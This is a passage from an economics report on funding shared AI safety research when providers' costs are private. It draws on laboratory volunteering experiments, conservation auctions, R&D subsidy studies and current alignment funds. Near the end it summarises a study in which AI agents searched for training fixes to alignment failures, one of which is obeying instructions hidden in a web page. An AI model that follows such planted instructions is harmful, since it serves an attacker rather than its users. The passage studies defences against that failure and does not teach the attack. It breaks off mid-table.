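Goeree and colleagues explain it by noise. In their account, people usually choose the better option, but influences the experimenter can't see sometimes change the decision. Even a little noise makes a large group unlikely to fail. If every member has at least a 10% chance of volunteering whatever the incentives, a group of 12 fails at most 28% of the time and a group of 50 less than 1%.

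Such noise is hard to tell apart from private costs. A person who happens to feel like volunteering this round has a low net cost that nobody else can observe, and in theory failure disappears in large groups if some costs can be close to zero. So the result is stronger evidence against the model with identical, known costs than against models with a wide range of private costs.

Healy and Pate's groups of six also departed from the private-cost prediction. Low-cost subjects volunteered 60% of the time, against a predicted 55%. That prediction treats the other five members' costs as independent, but in the experiment either all six members had the same cost or three had the low cost and three had the high cost. A low-cost subject who knew this should have volunteered only 42% of the time, and the predicted failure rate rises from 30% to 36%. The observed failure rate was 19%, just over half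 the revised prediction.

*Yes, I'll do it* (Kopányi-Peuker, 2018) tested groups of between 3 and about 100 people, who each played once. Volunteering did not rise or fall steadily as groups grew, and it was mostly above the equilibrium rate.

Hillenbrand, Werner and Winter (2025), in *Willingness to volunteer among remote workers is insensitive to the team size*, studied the question in a German online labor market, where the private cost was real work. More than 2,000 people each rated 30 online comments for hate speech and received €0.90. They could then volunteer to rate another 30. If at least one member of a team volunteered, everyone in the team received another €0.90. Workers knew how long the first batch had taken them and roughly how long it took others.

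Between 51% and 55% of workers volunteered, whether the team had 3, 30 or 300 members. Workers did respond to incentives. Among other workers, 68% of those who could earn the bonus only by doing the work themselves continued, compared with 27% of those offered no bonus. At that second rate, a team as large as 30 will almost certainly include someone who would do the work for nothing.

At these rates, a team of three fails about 10% of the time, and the larger teams almost never fail. But in a team of 300, about 160 people do a job that needs only one. If developers in the running example behaved the same way, several of them would pay for the same result.

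The evidence for a cut-off rule is weaker here than in the laboratory. The time a worker needed for the first batch, the obvious measure of cost, had no effect on volunteering, but workers who scored one standard deviation higher on an index of how costly the work felt had about 31% lower odds of volunteering. However, workers answered the index's questions after deciding whether to volunteer, and the index includes how interesting and important they found the task, so it partly measures whether they wanted to help.

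Workers who expected a teammate to volunteer were more likely to volunteer, the opposite of what free-riding predicts. Hillenbrand and colleagues suggest that people didn't want to look selfish, even to themselves. In a further experiment, the researchers told workers that the extra ratings had no use beyond the bonus, and group size then did affect volunteering.

### Talk before the decision

Palfrey and Rosenthal (1991), in *Testing for Effects of Cheap Talk in a Public Goods Game*, gave each of three players an endowment whose value only that player knew. If two players gave up their endowments, all three received a benefit. Contributing meant losing the endowment, so its value was a private cost. When the players decided without communicating, the data strongly supported the equilibrium prediction. When each player could first send one of two messages, such as yes or no, the results were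 mixed. Players relied heavily on the messages they received but were less systematic about the ones they sent.

*How Cheap Talk Enhances Efficiency in Public Goods Games* (2015) returns to groups of three that need two contributions, but adds explicit private costs. It compares two-valued messages, a longer list of numerical messages, and free text chat. Only chat raised efficiency significantly, and it reached the theoretical limit for that form of communication. One possible reason is that chat lets people decide which two should contribute when all three are willing, which they can't settle by each sending "yes". In the running example, the call for volunteers needed an organisation to make that choice, but these groups seem to have made it themselves.

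People may lie in such conversations. Cox and Stoddard gave each of three players a private hint about whether contributions would bring a high or a low return. Each player had a reason to exaggerate the return to encourage the others to contribute, yet the messages were largely truthful. When the experimenters increased the reward for exaggerating, players were less truthful and talk helped less. *Group size and common value public goods* (March 2026) reports an experiment in which exaggeration became more frequent in larger groups, although talk still led to more efficient contributions at every size.

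In both experiments, a player who exaggerates a benefit is trying to get the good produced. Exaggerating a cost can keep the good from being produced, so honesty about benefits may not carry over to costs.

A related experiment raises doubts about whether developers would learn as the waiting game assumes, with each month of inaction convincing them that their rivals' costs are high. In *Cursed Beliefs with Common-Value Public Goods*, Cox studied a good from which non-contributors could be excluded, so nobody could free-ride, but contributions still fell short of the equilibrium. In Cox's account, people judge the good by their own information alone and overlook that it gets produced mainly when others have favorable information about it. Developers that similarly failed to learn from each other's inaction would keep waiting for rivals that were never going to act.

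### Payment rules and honest reports

Groves payments are hard to test with small stakes because slightly misstating one's cost reduces one's payoff very little. In the running example, a developer with a cost of 40 gains 88 on average by telling the truth. Claiming 50 lowers that average by 0.5, and claiming 60 lowers it by 2. If an experimenter scaled the benefit of 60 down to $1, the larger misstatement would cost a subject about 3 cents.

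When a rule makes each participant's gain equal the whole group's surplus, the group loses no more from a lie than the liar does. An experiment could therefore find that most reports are false and that the group still makes nearly the best decision, so the share of honest reports is a poor measure of how well such a rule works.

Counting only the decisions can also overstate a mechanism's benefit, because it ignores the money the group loses. In the running example, A and B pay an average of 33.3 under Clarke's version, usually called the pivotal mechanism. Even if they report honestly, they keep only 53.3 of the 86.7, less than the 59.1 they get with no payment rule. The pivotal mechanism helps them only if somebody can return the money without changing anyone's reports, or if an outsider who receives it counts as part of society.

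The Groves–Ledyard mechanism balances its budget, but each person's best report depends on what the others report, so people have to predict each other well. The online workers predicted each other poorly. In teams of 30 and 300, it was practically certain that someone else would volunteer, but they put the chance at about 70% on average. The expected-externality payments would probably have the same weakness, because honesty is best under them only if the others are honest.

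*A mechanism requesting prices and quantities may increase the provision* (2023) reports a test of a different rule, using a project that harms its host, who therefore bears something like a provider's cost. The host and two beneficiaries each name a quantity and a price, either a contribution or a demand for compensation. The project goes ahead at the smallest quantity named if the contributions cover the building cost and the host's compensation. Letting the parties talk led to larger projects but didn't change how often a project went ahead. When a rule gives every party an effective veto, talking may therefore not help with the hardest part of the problem, which is reaching any agreement at all.

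Two recent experiments did not ask participants about their costs. *Participation Costs Narrow Democratic Cooperation* (Salahshour, Shabani and colleagues, 2026) reports an online experiment with 76 groups of five. Some groups voted on how to share the return from their contributions, while others split it equally. Contributions were higher with voting, and improved most over time when voting was free. When voting cost money, fewer people helped sustain the voting system. Members of a voting group need to see only who contributed, which is much easier to verify than what the contribution cost.

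Upadhyay (2025) reports an experiment in which people could form a coalition before contributing. Participants differed in how much they cared about the worst-off player, and each participant's preference was private. The coalition stage sorted them by these preferences and raised contributions. A safety agreement that developers join before any work begins might sort them similarly, although a developer could also join for the publicity.

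### From students to AI companies

The differences between treatments probably apply to developers better than the rates themselves do. Students with high costs volunteered 36% of the time, but that is no reason to expect the same rate from a company. The finding that hiding costs makes it harder for the right party to volunteer is more general, because it depends on what people can see rather than on who they are.

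Companies may well follow the theory more closely than students do. Goeree and colleagues explain the success of large groups by members who volunteer on a whim, and a board that has to approve a large research budget is unlikely to act that way. If so, developers would leave shared research undone more often than laboratory groups of the same size. But a company's staff may care about the work itself, as the online workers did, and the companies most committed to safety may do some research that brings them no commercial gain.

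Repeated interaction could increase or reduce contributions. Healy and Pate shuffled their groups so that nobody could build a reputation, but they mention other experiments in which people who met repeatedly learned to take turns. Two developers could also take turns, but with private costs, neither could tell whether a partner that skipped its turn was shirking or had an unusually expensive project. Even without reputations, subjects who had held back and still received the benefit were 7 percentage points less likely to volunteer in the next round. Similarly, a developer that has used others' research for years may be slow to start its own.

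Lawyers and accountants matter most for agreements, because they let companies write enforceable contracts and inspect some of each other's spending. The volunteering experiments don't allow such contracts. Their subjects also know their exact costs, whereas a research team has to estimate its own. A company that is unsure of its costs can more easily persuade itself and others that they are high.

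The stakes in the experiment differ from those facing AI developers in kind as well as in size. Healy and Pate's subjects could always gain by acting alone, since even the higher cost of 60 cents was below the $1 benefit. Their experiment therefore does not test research that costs each developer more than its own benefit, for which the running example required payments. Their subjects also did not compete with each other. A student who volunteered gave the others a dollar and was not harmed by their gain, whereas a developer that publishes a safety method may help a rival win its customers.

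## Field data from auctions and research programmes

Outside the laboratory, researchers have to infer costs from what people bid, what they spend or how they use their land. Conservation programs fit the theory most closely, because a government or charity buys a public good, such as wildlife habitat, from landowners whose costs are private.

### Tree planting in Malawi

Jack (2013), in *Private Information and the Allocation of Land Use Subsidies in Malawi*, tested whether an auction picks better providers than chance does. The World Agroforestry Centre offered farmers in 23 villages a contract to plant 50 seedlings on half an acre. It paid them for each tree still alive at four inspections over three years. Of the 433 households that took part, 228 entered a sealed-bid auction and 205 a lottery.

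The 85 households that won the auction each received the lowest rejected bid, 12,000 kwacha (about $86), so no household had a reason to ask for more than its true cost. The lottery group received an offer at the same price, and a draw chose 91 of those who accepted. Because the price was the same, a difference in tree survival between the two groups would show that bids contained useful information about the farmers.

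After three years, about 21 of the 50 trees were alive on an average auction winner's land, compared with about 16 on a lottery winner's. Including administration, each surviving tree cost $8.44 under the auction and about $10.95 under the lottery. Jack reports a 30% saving, which matches the difference as a share of the auction's cost, but the difference is 23% of the lottery's cost. The estimates are imprecise because there were so few villages, and the average difference over the three years is significant only at the 10% level.

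The program paid farmers only for living trees, but each contract also involved $125 of seedlings, training and monitoring, which was more than a farmer could earn from the contract. Choosing better farmers saved money because it spread that expense over more living trees.

The bids are hard to interpret as costs. Only 37% of the auction group bid low enough to win at 12,000 kwacha, yet 204 of the 205 lottery households accepted that price. Many bidders may have asked for more than their true cost, even though the organisers had told them that this was a bad strategy, or some lottery households may have accepted a price that didn't cover their costs. Jack leaves the question open and so gives no figure for information rents. The auction could still select low-cost farmers, because it only needed them to bid less than high-cost ones.

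Jack also simulated choosing farmers by characteristics that a survey can record, such as household size, land and past tree planting. A simple rule did worse than the auction. A rule that weighted all the survey data by how well each characteristic had predicted tree survival could do better than the auction, but a buyer would need results from an earlier program to work out the weights. The auction's advantage was larger after six months than after three years, which suggests that farmers knew more about their immediate costs than about later ones.

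### Habitat in Australia

Stoneham, Chaudhri and colleagues (2003), in *Auctions for conservation contracts*, describe BushTender, a pilot auction in the state of Victoria. Landholders offered to protect native vegetation for three years by fencing out livestock, controlling weeds and leaving fallen timber in place. The government received 98 bids and accepted 73, at a total cost of A$400,000 for 3,160 hectares. It ranked the bids by

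(significance of the site × expected improvement) / price asked

and accepted them in order until the money ran out. Unlike the auction in Malawi, BushTender paid each winner the amount it had asked for.

Stoneham and colleagues estimate that a scheme with one fixed price per unit of biodiversity would have cost about A$2.7 million for the same result, nearly seven times as much as the auction. They also calculate that a fixed-price scheme with the auction's budget would have bought about 25% less. The two estimates differ so much because a price of roughly A$0.46 a unit would have been enough for three quarters of the biodiversity, but buying all of it would have meant paying everyone A$2.30, the cost of the most expensive unit. The 25% estimate is more useful to a funder with a limited budget.

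Both estimates assume that landholders would have asked for the same amounts under either scheme. Stoneham and colleagues acknowledge that this is unlikely, because bidders who are paid what they bid have reason to ask for more than their costs. In their model, the best bid equals the landholder's cost plus an information rent, which is larger when a higher bid would only slightly reduce the chance of winning.

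The running example shows how misleading it can be to treat bids as costs. Suppose a funder always buys from the cheaper of two outside providers and pays the winner its own bid. A provider with cost c then does best to bid halfway between c and 100, so the winning bid averages 66.7 and the losing bid 83.3. Paying the winner the losing bid instead would also cost the funder 66.7 on average, because both providers would then bid their true costs. Half of that payment is rent under either rule. But somebody who treated the bids of 66.7 and 83.3 as costs would conclude that paying the winner its own bid saves 16.7.

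BushTender's real saving over a fixed price is therefore probably smaller than either estimate, and its data can't separate rents from costs. The government tried to limit rents by not telling landholders how significant their sites were. A landholder who knows that a rare plant grows nowhere else can ask for far more than it costs to protect. Stoneham and colleagues cite laboratory experiments in which bidders stayed closer to their costs when they lacked this information.

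Rents may also grow when a buyer repeats an auction. *Assessing the performance of conservation auctions* reports laboratory experiments in two countries in which auctions did better than fixed prices only the first time they were run. Stoneham and colleagues describe a similar pattern in early rounds of an American program, where landowners learned the highest price the government would accept and raised their bids to match it.

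### Paying for land that would have been conserved anyway

The Conservation Reserve Program pays landowners $1.6 billion to $1.8 billion a year to stop growing crops on environmentally sensitive land for ten years. *Additionality and Asymmetric Information in Environmental Markets* (Aspelund and Russo, 2024) studies the seven auctions held between 2009 and 2021, which attracted an average of about 37,000 bidders each. The government scores each offer on its environmental value and price, and accepts every offer that scores above a cut-off.

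Landowners can't predict the cut-off exactly, so those just above it should be much like those just below. Aspelund and Russo used satellite data to compare how the two groups used their land afterwards. Among these landowners, the share of land used for crops was eight percentage points lower for winners than for losers. If every contract had changed what the owner did, the difference would have been about four times as large.

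Only about a quarter of these marginal contracts were "additional", meaning that the owner would have grown crops without one. In the other three quarters, the government paid for conservation it would have had for free. At the average bid of $83 an acre, each additional acre conserved at the cut-off would therefore cost about $320 a year. Aerial photographs of more than 1,000 fields showed no evidence of cheating, and there was no sign that winners had moved their crops to other fields.

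Choosing the cheapest offers makes the problem worse. In the 2016 auction the government rejected 82% of bidders, so Aspelund and Russo could see what most bidders did without a contract. Those who had asked for less were less likely to grow crops. Owners of poor land earn little from farming it, so they can accept a low payment, but they probably wouldn't have planted it anyway.

To measure the cost to society, Aspelund and Russo needed the landowners' private costs, which they inferred from bids. Suppose an owner asks for $83 an acre, and asking for one dollar more would reduce the chance of winning by 4% of its current level. The owner would ask for the extra dollar unless winning at $83 already brought a profit of about $25 an acre, so the owner's cost must be about $58. The real calculation is harder because owners also choose among different kinds of contract. Changes in the scoring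 rule helped them narrow down the costs. The method assumes that owners bid in their own interest, which the Malawi results give some reason to doubt.

On these estimates, each auction raises welfare by $126 million compared with having no program, but that is only 15% of the gain from the best possible choice of contracts. A scoring rule that took account of each owner's likely behavior without a contract would add $284 million per auction. Replacing the current auction with a Groves–Clarke mechanism that ignored this behavior would reduce welfare even though it would make honest bidding worthwhile, so a funder could learn every provider's true cost and still choose the wrong contracts.

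A buyer can also offer a choice of contracts designed so that owners who need payment choose differently from those who don't. Mason and Plantinga's *Contracting for Impure Public Goods* simulates a 50-million-acre increase in American forest and finds that the best such contracts would cost the government about $4 billion a year less than a uniform subsidy.

Paying people for work they would have done anyway was probably less of a problem in Malawi, where few farmers planted trees without encouragement. It may have been more of a problem in BushTender, whose participants were more likely than their neighbors to belong to environmental organisations. Some might have left their fallen timber in place without being paid.

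### How much research benefits other companies

Research funders face the same two unknowns, the provider's cost and what the provider would have done without the money. They also have to judge how much other people will gain from the research.

In *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013) estimated how American companies' research affects other companies. It can help those that use similar technology and hurt those that sell similar products. To separate the two effects, they measured how closely companies' patents overlapped and, separately, how closely their product markets did. They used changes in tax incentives to find variation in research spending that didn't simply reflect a company's own prospects. The benefits to others were much larger than the losses to rivals. They estimated the return to society at about 55%, compared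 with 21% for the company that did the research.

*Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?* (Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen, 2019), an update, found a ratio of about four to one and no long-term decline in spillovers. The running example assumes a ratio of two to one, since each developer gains 60 from a result worth 120 to the pair. That looks reasonable or even low by comparison, but the estimates cover ordinary commercial research. They measure benefits through companies' performance, so they would miss most of the value of preventing harm to the public. They would also include, as a benefit, any finding that made a rival's AI system more capable and more dangerous.

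### Subsidies and contests

A subsidy may not be worth its cost even if the project greatly benefits others. Takalo, Tanayama and Toivanen (2013), in *Estimating the Benefits of Targeted R&D Subsidies*, used data on individual projects in Finland, where a public agency decides which applicants to support. They modelled firms' decisions to apply to estimate the cost of applying, firms' investment to estimate their expected profit, and the agency's level of support to estimate the benefits it expects for everyone else. They estimate a social return of 30% to 50% on the subsidies, with large differences between projects. If the agency misjudges which projects help others, these estimates will reflect its mistake.

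Takalo, Tanayama and Toivanen (2023) compared whole systems of support and found that subsidies and tax credits both raised research spending and spillovers well above the level without support, but neither improved overall welfare. The best tax credit covered 24% of research spending, while Finland's actual subsidies covered 36% on average.

Such a result is possible partly because the government pays for work that would have happened anyway. Suppose a 24% credit raises a firm's research spending from 100 to 110. The government pays 26.4 to get 10 of extra research. If each unit of tax revenue costs the economy an additional 0.2, raising the money wastes 5.3. The policy then does good only if each extra unit of research benefits others by more than half its cost.

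VATT's *Increasing R&D subsidies and tax incentives pays off*, another Finnish study, reports a more optimistic result: the best policy would direct support to the most productive research firms, but uniform support would also raise welfare. The researchers accept that no agency can target firms perfectly by their ability to innovate. The disagreement between these studies suggests that the case for a general subsidy depends heavily on modelling choices.

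The US Department of Defense buys research through contests. Its Small Business Innovation Research program pays several firms to work on the same problem, then may buy a finished product from one of them. Bhattacharya (2021), in *An Empirical Model of R&D Procurement Contests*, estimated what the products were worth and what they cost to develop. The department's records show research spending and procurement contracts, but not these values and development costs. The method relies on conditions such as firms with more valuable projects spending more on research, and firms delivering only projects that are worth more than they cost (Bhattacharya, 2018 working paper).

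A better design could substantially increase the total surplus, and simple changes such as inviting more firms could achieve up to half of that gain. But these simple changes would leave the department worse off. To see how this can happen, suppose, with invented numbers, that each firm has an even chance of producing a design worth 60, and that the funder pays each firm 10 for research and keeps half the value of a successful design.

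| Firms invited | Chance of a design | Total surplus | Funder's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 50% | 20 | 5 |
| Two | 75% | 25 | 2.5 |

The second firm raises the design's expected value by 15 and costs 10, but the funder pays the whole 10 and receives only half of the 15. In the earlier auction, a second provider was very valuable to the funder because the funder paid nobody until it had chosen a winner. When the funder has to pay for research that may fail, it may invite too few teams.

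A government that cares about everyone's gains should then invite more firms than its budget office would like. The same would apply to a safety institute if the extra surplus went to the public or to other researchers. If it went mainly to a developer as profit, the institute would have less reason to accept the loss.

### What transfers to safety research

The conservation programs all had something to count or photograph. Inspectors in Malawi could count living trees, and satellites can tell a wheat field from grassland. The tree count was still a proxy for a benefit that came much later. Jack cites projections that the carbon stored by each tree would be worth $0.26 after three years and $19.70 after 20 to 25 years. Foresters can estimate how much carbon a growing tree will store, but nobody has an equally reliable way to estimate how much an interpretability method will reduce the risk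 from AI systems that don't exist yet.

BushTender is therefore a better guide for safety funders than the tree contracts. Its managers couldn't cheaply measure the effect on wildlife, so they paid for agreed actions, such as fencing and weed control, and inspected about a third of participants each year. The government bore the risk that these actions would do less good than the ecologists expected. A safety funder can similarly pay for a number of experiments, a working tool or a replication of someone else's result, and bear the risk that the work turns out to be unimportant.

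An auction still requires someone to judge in advance which actions are valuable. Stoneham and colleagues found that unsuccessful bids usually failed because they offered little conservation value, not because they asked for too much money. The improvement offered also varied far more between bids than the price did. If safety proposals differ in the same way, a funder will gain more from good reviewers than from a clever payment rule. If scores are inaccurate, the money could go to whoever has learned to write for the reviewers.

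Strong price competition could be harmful. Carril, Gonzalez-Lira and Walker (2026), writing about defence procurement, point out that competition can lower prices but also lead to poor execution. This matters most when a buyer cannot easily describe the work or check its quality, as with open-ended safety research.

Safety funders would also have far fewer bidders. Even BushTender, a small pilot, received 98 bids, but only a handful of developers can run experiments inside a frontier model. Each developer knows that only it can sell access to its own unreleased system, so a funder can't keep the price down by hiding this. The same developers would probably bid in every round and learn what the funder was willing to pay.

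### Developers that would do the work anyway

The problem Aspelund and Russo found may be especially serious for AI developers, because many of them have commercial reasons to do safety work. For example, customers dislike products that leak private data or give abusive answers. A developer that already plans to fix such a problem can offer to do it for very little money, just as the owner of poor farmland can offer to leave it unfarmed for very little.

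Suppose a funder can support one of two projects, each worth 100 to outsiders. Developer A has a 90% chance of doing its project without support, because the project also improves its product. It asks for 10 to cover the paperwork. Developer B has a 10% chance of doing its project without support, and asks for 50.

| | Price | Expected benefit the payment adds | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's project | 10 | 10 | 0 |
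| B's project | 50 | 90 | 40 |

The cheaper offer adds nothing on balance. To choose well, the funder has to multiply each project's value by the chance that the funding will change what the developer does. Neither developer has a reason to reveal that chance honestly, and A's low price is a reason to be wary of its offer.

Some evidence of what applicants would do without funding is available before the decision. In the Conservation Reserve Program, soil quality helped predict which owners would grow crops without a contract. For safety research, a funder could ask how directly the work would improve a product, whether the developer already has staff on it, and whether customers or regulators already demand it. But if existing staff count against an application, developers may delay hiring until they have applied. The conservation program avoids a similar problem by judging eligibility on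 how owners used their land several years before the auction. A safety funder could use old staffing and publication records, though these go out of date much faster than land-use records.

A funder could also check how many of the developers it turned down did the proposed work anyway. With only a few dozen applications, it couldn't repeat Aspelund and Russo's comparison of nearly identical winners and losers, but it might learn that it had been paying for routine product work. It would need the developers' cooperation, because it can't observe their internal research from outside. University groups are easier to check, and because they have no products to sell, they are less likely to have done the work without funding, though another funder might have supported them.

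Sometimes a developer would do the research without outside funding but would not publish it. Suppose a developer will spend 50 on a study for its own use, and publishing the results would cost it another 10. A funder that pays 60 for the published study gains only the publication, which it could have had for 10. It could instead wait until the study is finished and offer to pay for its release. However, a developer that expects such offers might hold back results it would otherwise have published without payment.

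## What AI developers and funders do at present

AI developers give away some safety research that no outsider has paid for. In August 2026, researchers from Anthropic and the University of California, Berkeley published a way to automate part of this work, along with their code and tests (Chen, Wen and Kirchner 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*). They ran most of their experiments on small models that Alibaba, Google, Meta, Microsoft and the Allen Institute for AI had released for anyone to download, and checked the results with Petri, a free tool for auditing how a model behaves over a whole conversation. Anthropic's staff therefore relied on what its competitors had released, though a single paper can't be used to measure how much developers hold back.

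### What outsiders can't see

Chen and colleagues also had one Anthropic model, Claude Sonnet 5, retrain an early version of another, Claude Opus 4.8. The retrained model scored 65% on an alignment audit, against 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full training. The retraining used about 2,400 examples, which Chen and colleagues compare with the roughly 300,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers in Tülu 3, an openly documented training recipe. A comparison with Anthropic's own training of Opus 4.8 would be more informative about what alignment costs a frontier developer.

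Developers have no common standard for reporting how many people work on safety, what they spend, or how much computing power they use for it. Any such figure would also depend on what counts as safety work. A company with 50 people studying catastrophic risks and 300 making its products more reliable could truthfully report a safety staff of 50 or 350.

Outsiders also could not check whether OpenAI kept its best-known promise about safety spending. In July 2023 the company promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Both leaders of the team responsible left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded it. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that his team had sometimes struggled for computing power. Fortune reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team never received the promised share, but outsiders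 had no usage records to confirm this.

The promise was also less generous than it may have sounded. If a company has 100 units of computing power when it promises 20% of it, and 1,000 units a few years later, it still owes 20 units, or 2% of the later total. Keeping the promise may also mean giving up more profit over time, because each successful product is another profitable use for the same chips.

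### Grants from governments, companies and philanthropists

Outside funders disclose more than AI developers do. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, launched a fund called the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services also support it, so competing AI companies are contributing to the same fund. In theory, each would rather leave this to the others. But the sums are small for companies of their size, and contributing also earns them some goodwill from a government that may regulate them.

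The Alignment Project reimburses all of a project's eligible costs, normally between £50,000 and £1 million, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Cost Guidance*. Teams need records of the staff time they charge for and receipts for travel. Under UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, teams are paid monthly in arrears, after reporting on their milestones. They therefore don't have to finance years of work before being paid, as they might if they were competing for a prize.

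These records make it hard for a team to charge for work it didn't do, but they don't show whether it could have done the same work with fewer people. A team that gets all its costs back has little reason to find out. The selection rules don't put much pressure on costs either. Reviewers ask whether a proposal is relevant, feasible, innovative and useful in practice, and whether the team can deliver it on a reasonable budget, but they give no explicit credit to a team that could do the work for half the usual price.

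UK AISI's overhead rules let teams use what they know about their own costs. A team can claim nothing, claim 20% of its labor costs without further paperwork, or calculate its overheads and have UK AISI review them. Suppose two teams each spend £500,000 on labor, and their true overheads are £40,000 and £150,000. The first team will claim the flat 20%, or £100,000, which is £60,000 more than its overheads. The second will calculate its overheads so that it can claim the full £150,000. The extra £60,000 is an information rent, which UK AISI pays in exchange for simpler administration.

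UK AISI learns something about costs before it commits funding. It assigns each shortlisted team an expert who spends four weeks helping to refine the proposal, and a separate panel then reviews the result. It also excludes activities that others already fully fund, which somewhat reduces the risk of paying for work that would have happened anyway.

Philanthropic funders have more freedom. In *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) offered about $40 million over five months, in grants of $50,000 to $5 million. The grants could cover a single project, a new professor's laboratory or an institute's general running costs. General support gives a funder even less control over costs than reimbursement does, because the money isn't tied to a particular result.

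A funder can create new providers. According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), the Alignment Project doesn't pay for training or for setting up an organisation, and UK AISI recommends that the projects it funds directly last four to six months. Projects with other backers can run for up to two years. Short projects favour teams that already have staff. In the earlier auction example, finding a second provider was worth more to the funder than setting the best price for one, so paying to start new groups may be a good way to reduce rents later.

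Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in 2023. Its AI Safety Fund started with more than $10 million from those companies and several philanthropists, and awards grants to independent researchers.

| Fund | Announced money | How it pays |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project | £27 million | Reimburses costs monthly, after milestone reports |
| Open Philanthropy's 2025 call | About $40 million | Grants for projects or general support |
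| AI Safety Fund | Over $10 million at launch | Grants for selected proposals |

The funders' public rules cover eligible costs in much more detail than ownership of the results. Neither of UK AISI's two guidance documents assigns ownership, which leaves it to the funding agreement that each team signs. Applicants must explain how they will spread or apply their findings. But the Alignment Project also offers venture capital for commercial alignment products, and a company that sells its method may not want to give it away. If the purpose is shared research, the agreement should settle ownership before the work starts, while the funder can still choose another team.

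Teams also need to know whether there will be another round. In February 2026, the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* said a second round was due to open, and UK AISI expected to take applications that summer. By August, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* page said a similar program was unlikely in 2026, though it mentioned further academic grants. A research group that had kept staff on for the second round would have borne the cost of waiting.

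### Joint research and competition law

Developers that want to work together directly have to consider competition law. American law prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade but is fairly lenient toward joint research. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts must weigh a research venture's benefits against any harm to competition. If the venture's members have notified the authorities and later lose a case, they generally owe actual damages rather than triple damages. The European Union automatically exempts many research agreements between competitors if their combined market share is no more than 25% and all of them get full access to the results. The largest AI developers could easily exceed that share together. They would then have to justify their agreement on its merits, though it wouldn't be illegal by default.

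Under antitrust law, sharing a safety method is much easier to defend than agreeing to delay a product or limit its capabilities, since such an agreement may harm customers even if its purpose is safety. Sharing cost information is also sensitive. The US National Cooperative Research and Production Act doesn't protect competitors that exchange information about costs or prices that their joint venture doesn't need.

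The cost-sharing agreements described earlier require developers to report their costs, and the resulting payments can reveal those costs to other developers even if the reports go only to an independent administrator. Under the expected-externality rule, a developer with a cost of 70 pays 16.5 to one with a cost of 40, and can work out the other's cost exactly from the payment and its own cost. Under the rule with a reference cost of 50, it pays 25 and can infer only that the other's cost is at most 50. Competition law may therefore be a reason to choose a payment rule that looks slightly worse on purely economic grounds.

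Pooled funds such as the Alignment Project largely avoid the problem, because developers contribute money and someone else deals with the providers. Joint tests of unreleased models are harder to arrange this way. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* suggests that a government insurance requirement could protect cooperation on safety practices from competition law. The requirement alone might not be enough, however, and developers would probably want explicit protection in the statute.

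### How large the shortfall might be

None of these figures measures how much worthwhile research goes undone. The International AI Safety Report 2026 discusses harm to outsiders without estimating this amount, and the argument from spillovers doesn't include an estimate either. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* does support that argument with evidence that knowledge and other intangible assets spill over to competitors more than physical assets do.

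Applications for funding provide a little more evidence of unmet demand. The Alignment Project received over 800 applications, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. Most of the rejected applications may have been weak, but the 41 that were shortlisted and not funded are more informative. Dividing £27 million among 60 projects gives £450,000 each. If all 41 deserved funding and needed that amount, they would have cost about £18 million more. This is a rough guess at the unmet demand in a single round, and it is probably too high, since some of the 41 must have failed on quality.

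Open Philanthropy expected that it could spend substantially more than $40 million if it received enough good applications, so for that funder, good proposals may have been scarcer than money. Safety research could still be underprovided, because researchers who expect low pay or uncertain funding go into other work, but a larger budget wouldn't fix that quickly.

There is also good reason to doubt that the shortfall is large everywhere, because customers want products that work. The ten failures that Chen and colleagues study include inventing facts, leaking personal data and obeying instructions hidden in a web page, and a developer that fixes these has a better product to sell. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* accepts that ordinary users can judge everyday reliability fairly well. Business customers find it harder to foresee what a widely used system will do, but insurers have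 begun to sell them cover for ordinary AI failures. The market does much less to reduce the risk of rare disasters, which customers can't observe and which may fall mostly on other people.

Shared research is also more likely to be done when one party gets most of the benefit. Suppose that, of the running example's total benefit of 120, A gains 100 and B gains 20. When both decide once and without payment, A always does the research, because its cost never exceeds 100, and B never does.

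| Benefit to A and B | Research never done | Average surplus |
|---|---|---|
| 60 and 60 | 39% | 59.1 |
| 100 and 20 | 0% | 70.0 |

The surplus is still below the first best of 86.7, since B would have been the cheaper provider half the time. But if one developer expects to have most of the market, private costs may affect who does the research more than whether it gets done. A large market share doesn't help with benefits to the public, which even the largest developer can't collect.

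Developers publish some safety research without being paid for it, but this is limited evidence against a shortfall, because they may publish to attract researchers or to look responsible, and they choose what to release. A company can publish many papers and still hold back the one its competitors would find most useful. The case for underprovision seems strongest for research that addresses rare, severe failures and doesn't improve a product, and weakest for research that customers would pay for anyway.

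### When AI systems do the research

Falling research costs could change these conclusions. Chen and colleagues gave teams of five AI agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, one alignment failure per team to reduce. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one chip and received a score. It then shared the result with the other agents and tried again, for up to 48 hours. The researchers rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. For all ten failures, the top-scoring method beat the untrained model on a test hidden from the agents. The selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

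For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours developing ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for each failure, after 6.4 hours on average. But the people couldn't test and revise their ideas, and the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts, so luck inflated it somewhat. Chen and colleagues treat the result as evidence for a division of labor in which people build the tests, agents search for methods, and people refine what the agents find.

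An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, and the people were paid $150 an hour. At those rates, eight hours of a person's time cost $1,200, while running five agents cost $960 for 48 hours and $128 for 6.4 hours. These figures exclude the chips used for training and the work of building the tests and software.

Suppose automation lowered each developer's cost in the running example to somewhere between 0 and 20. If both developers decide once, without payment, the cut-off cost is 15.

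| Range of costs | Nobody does it | Both do it | Average surplus | First best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
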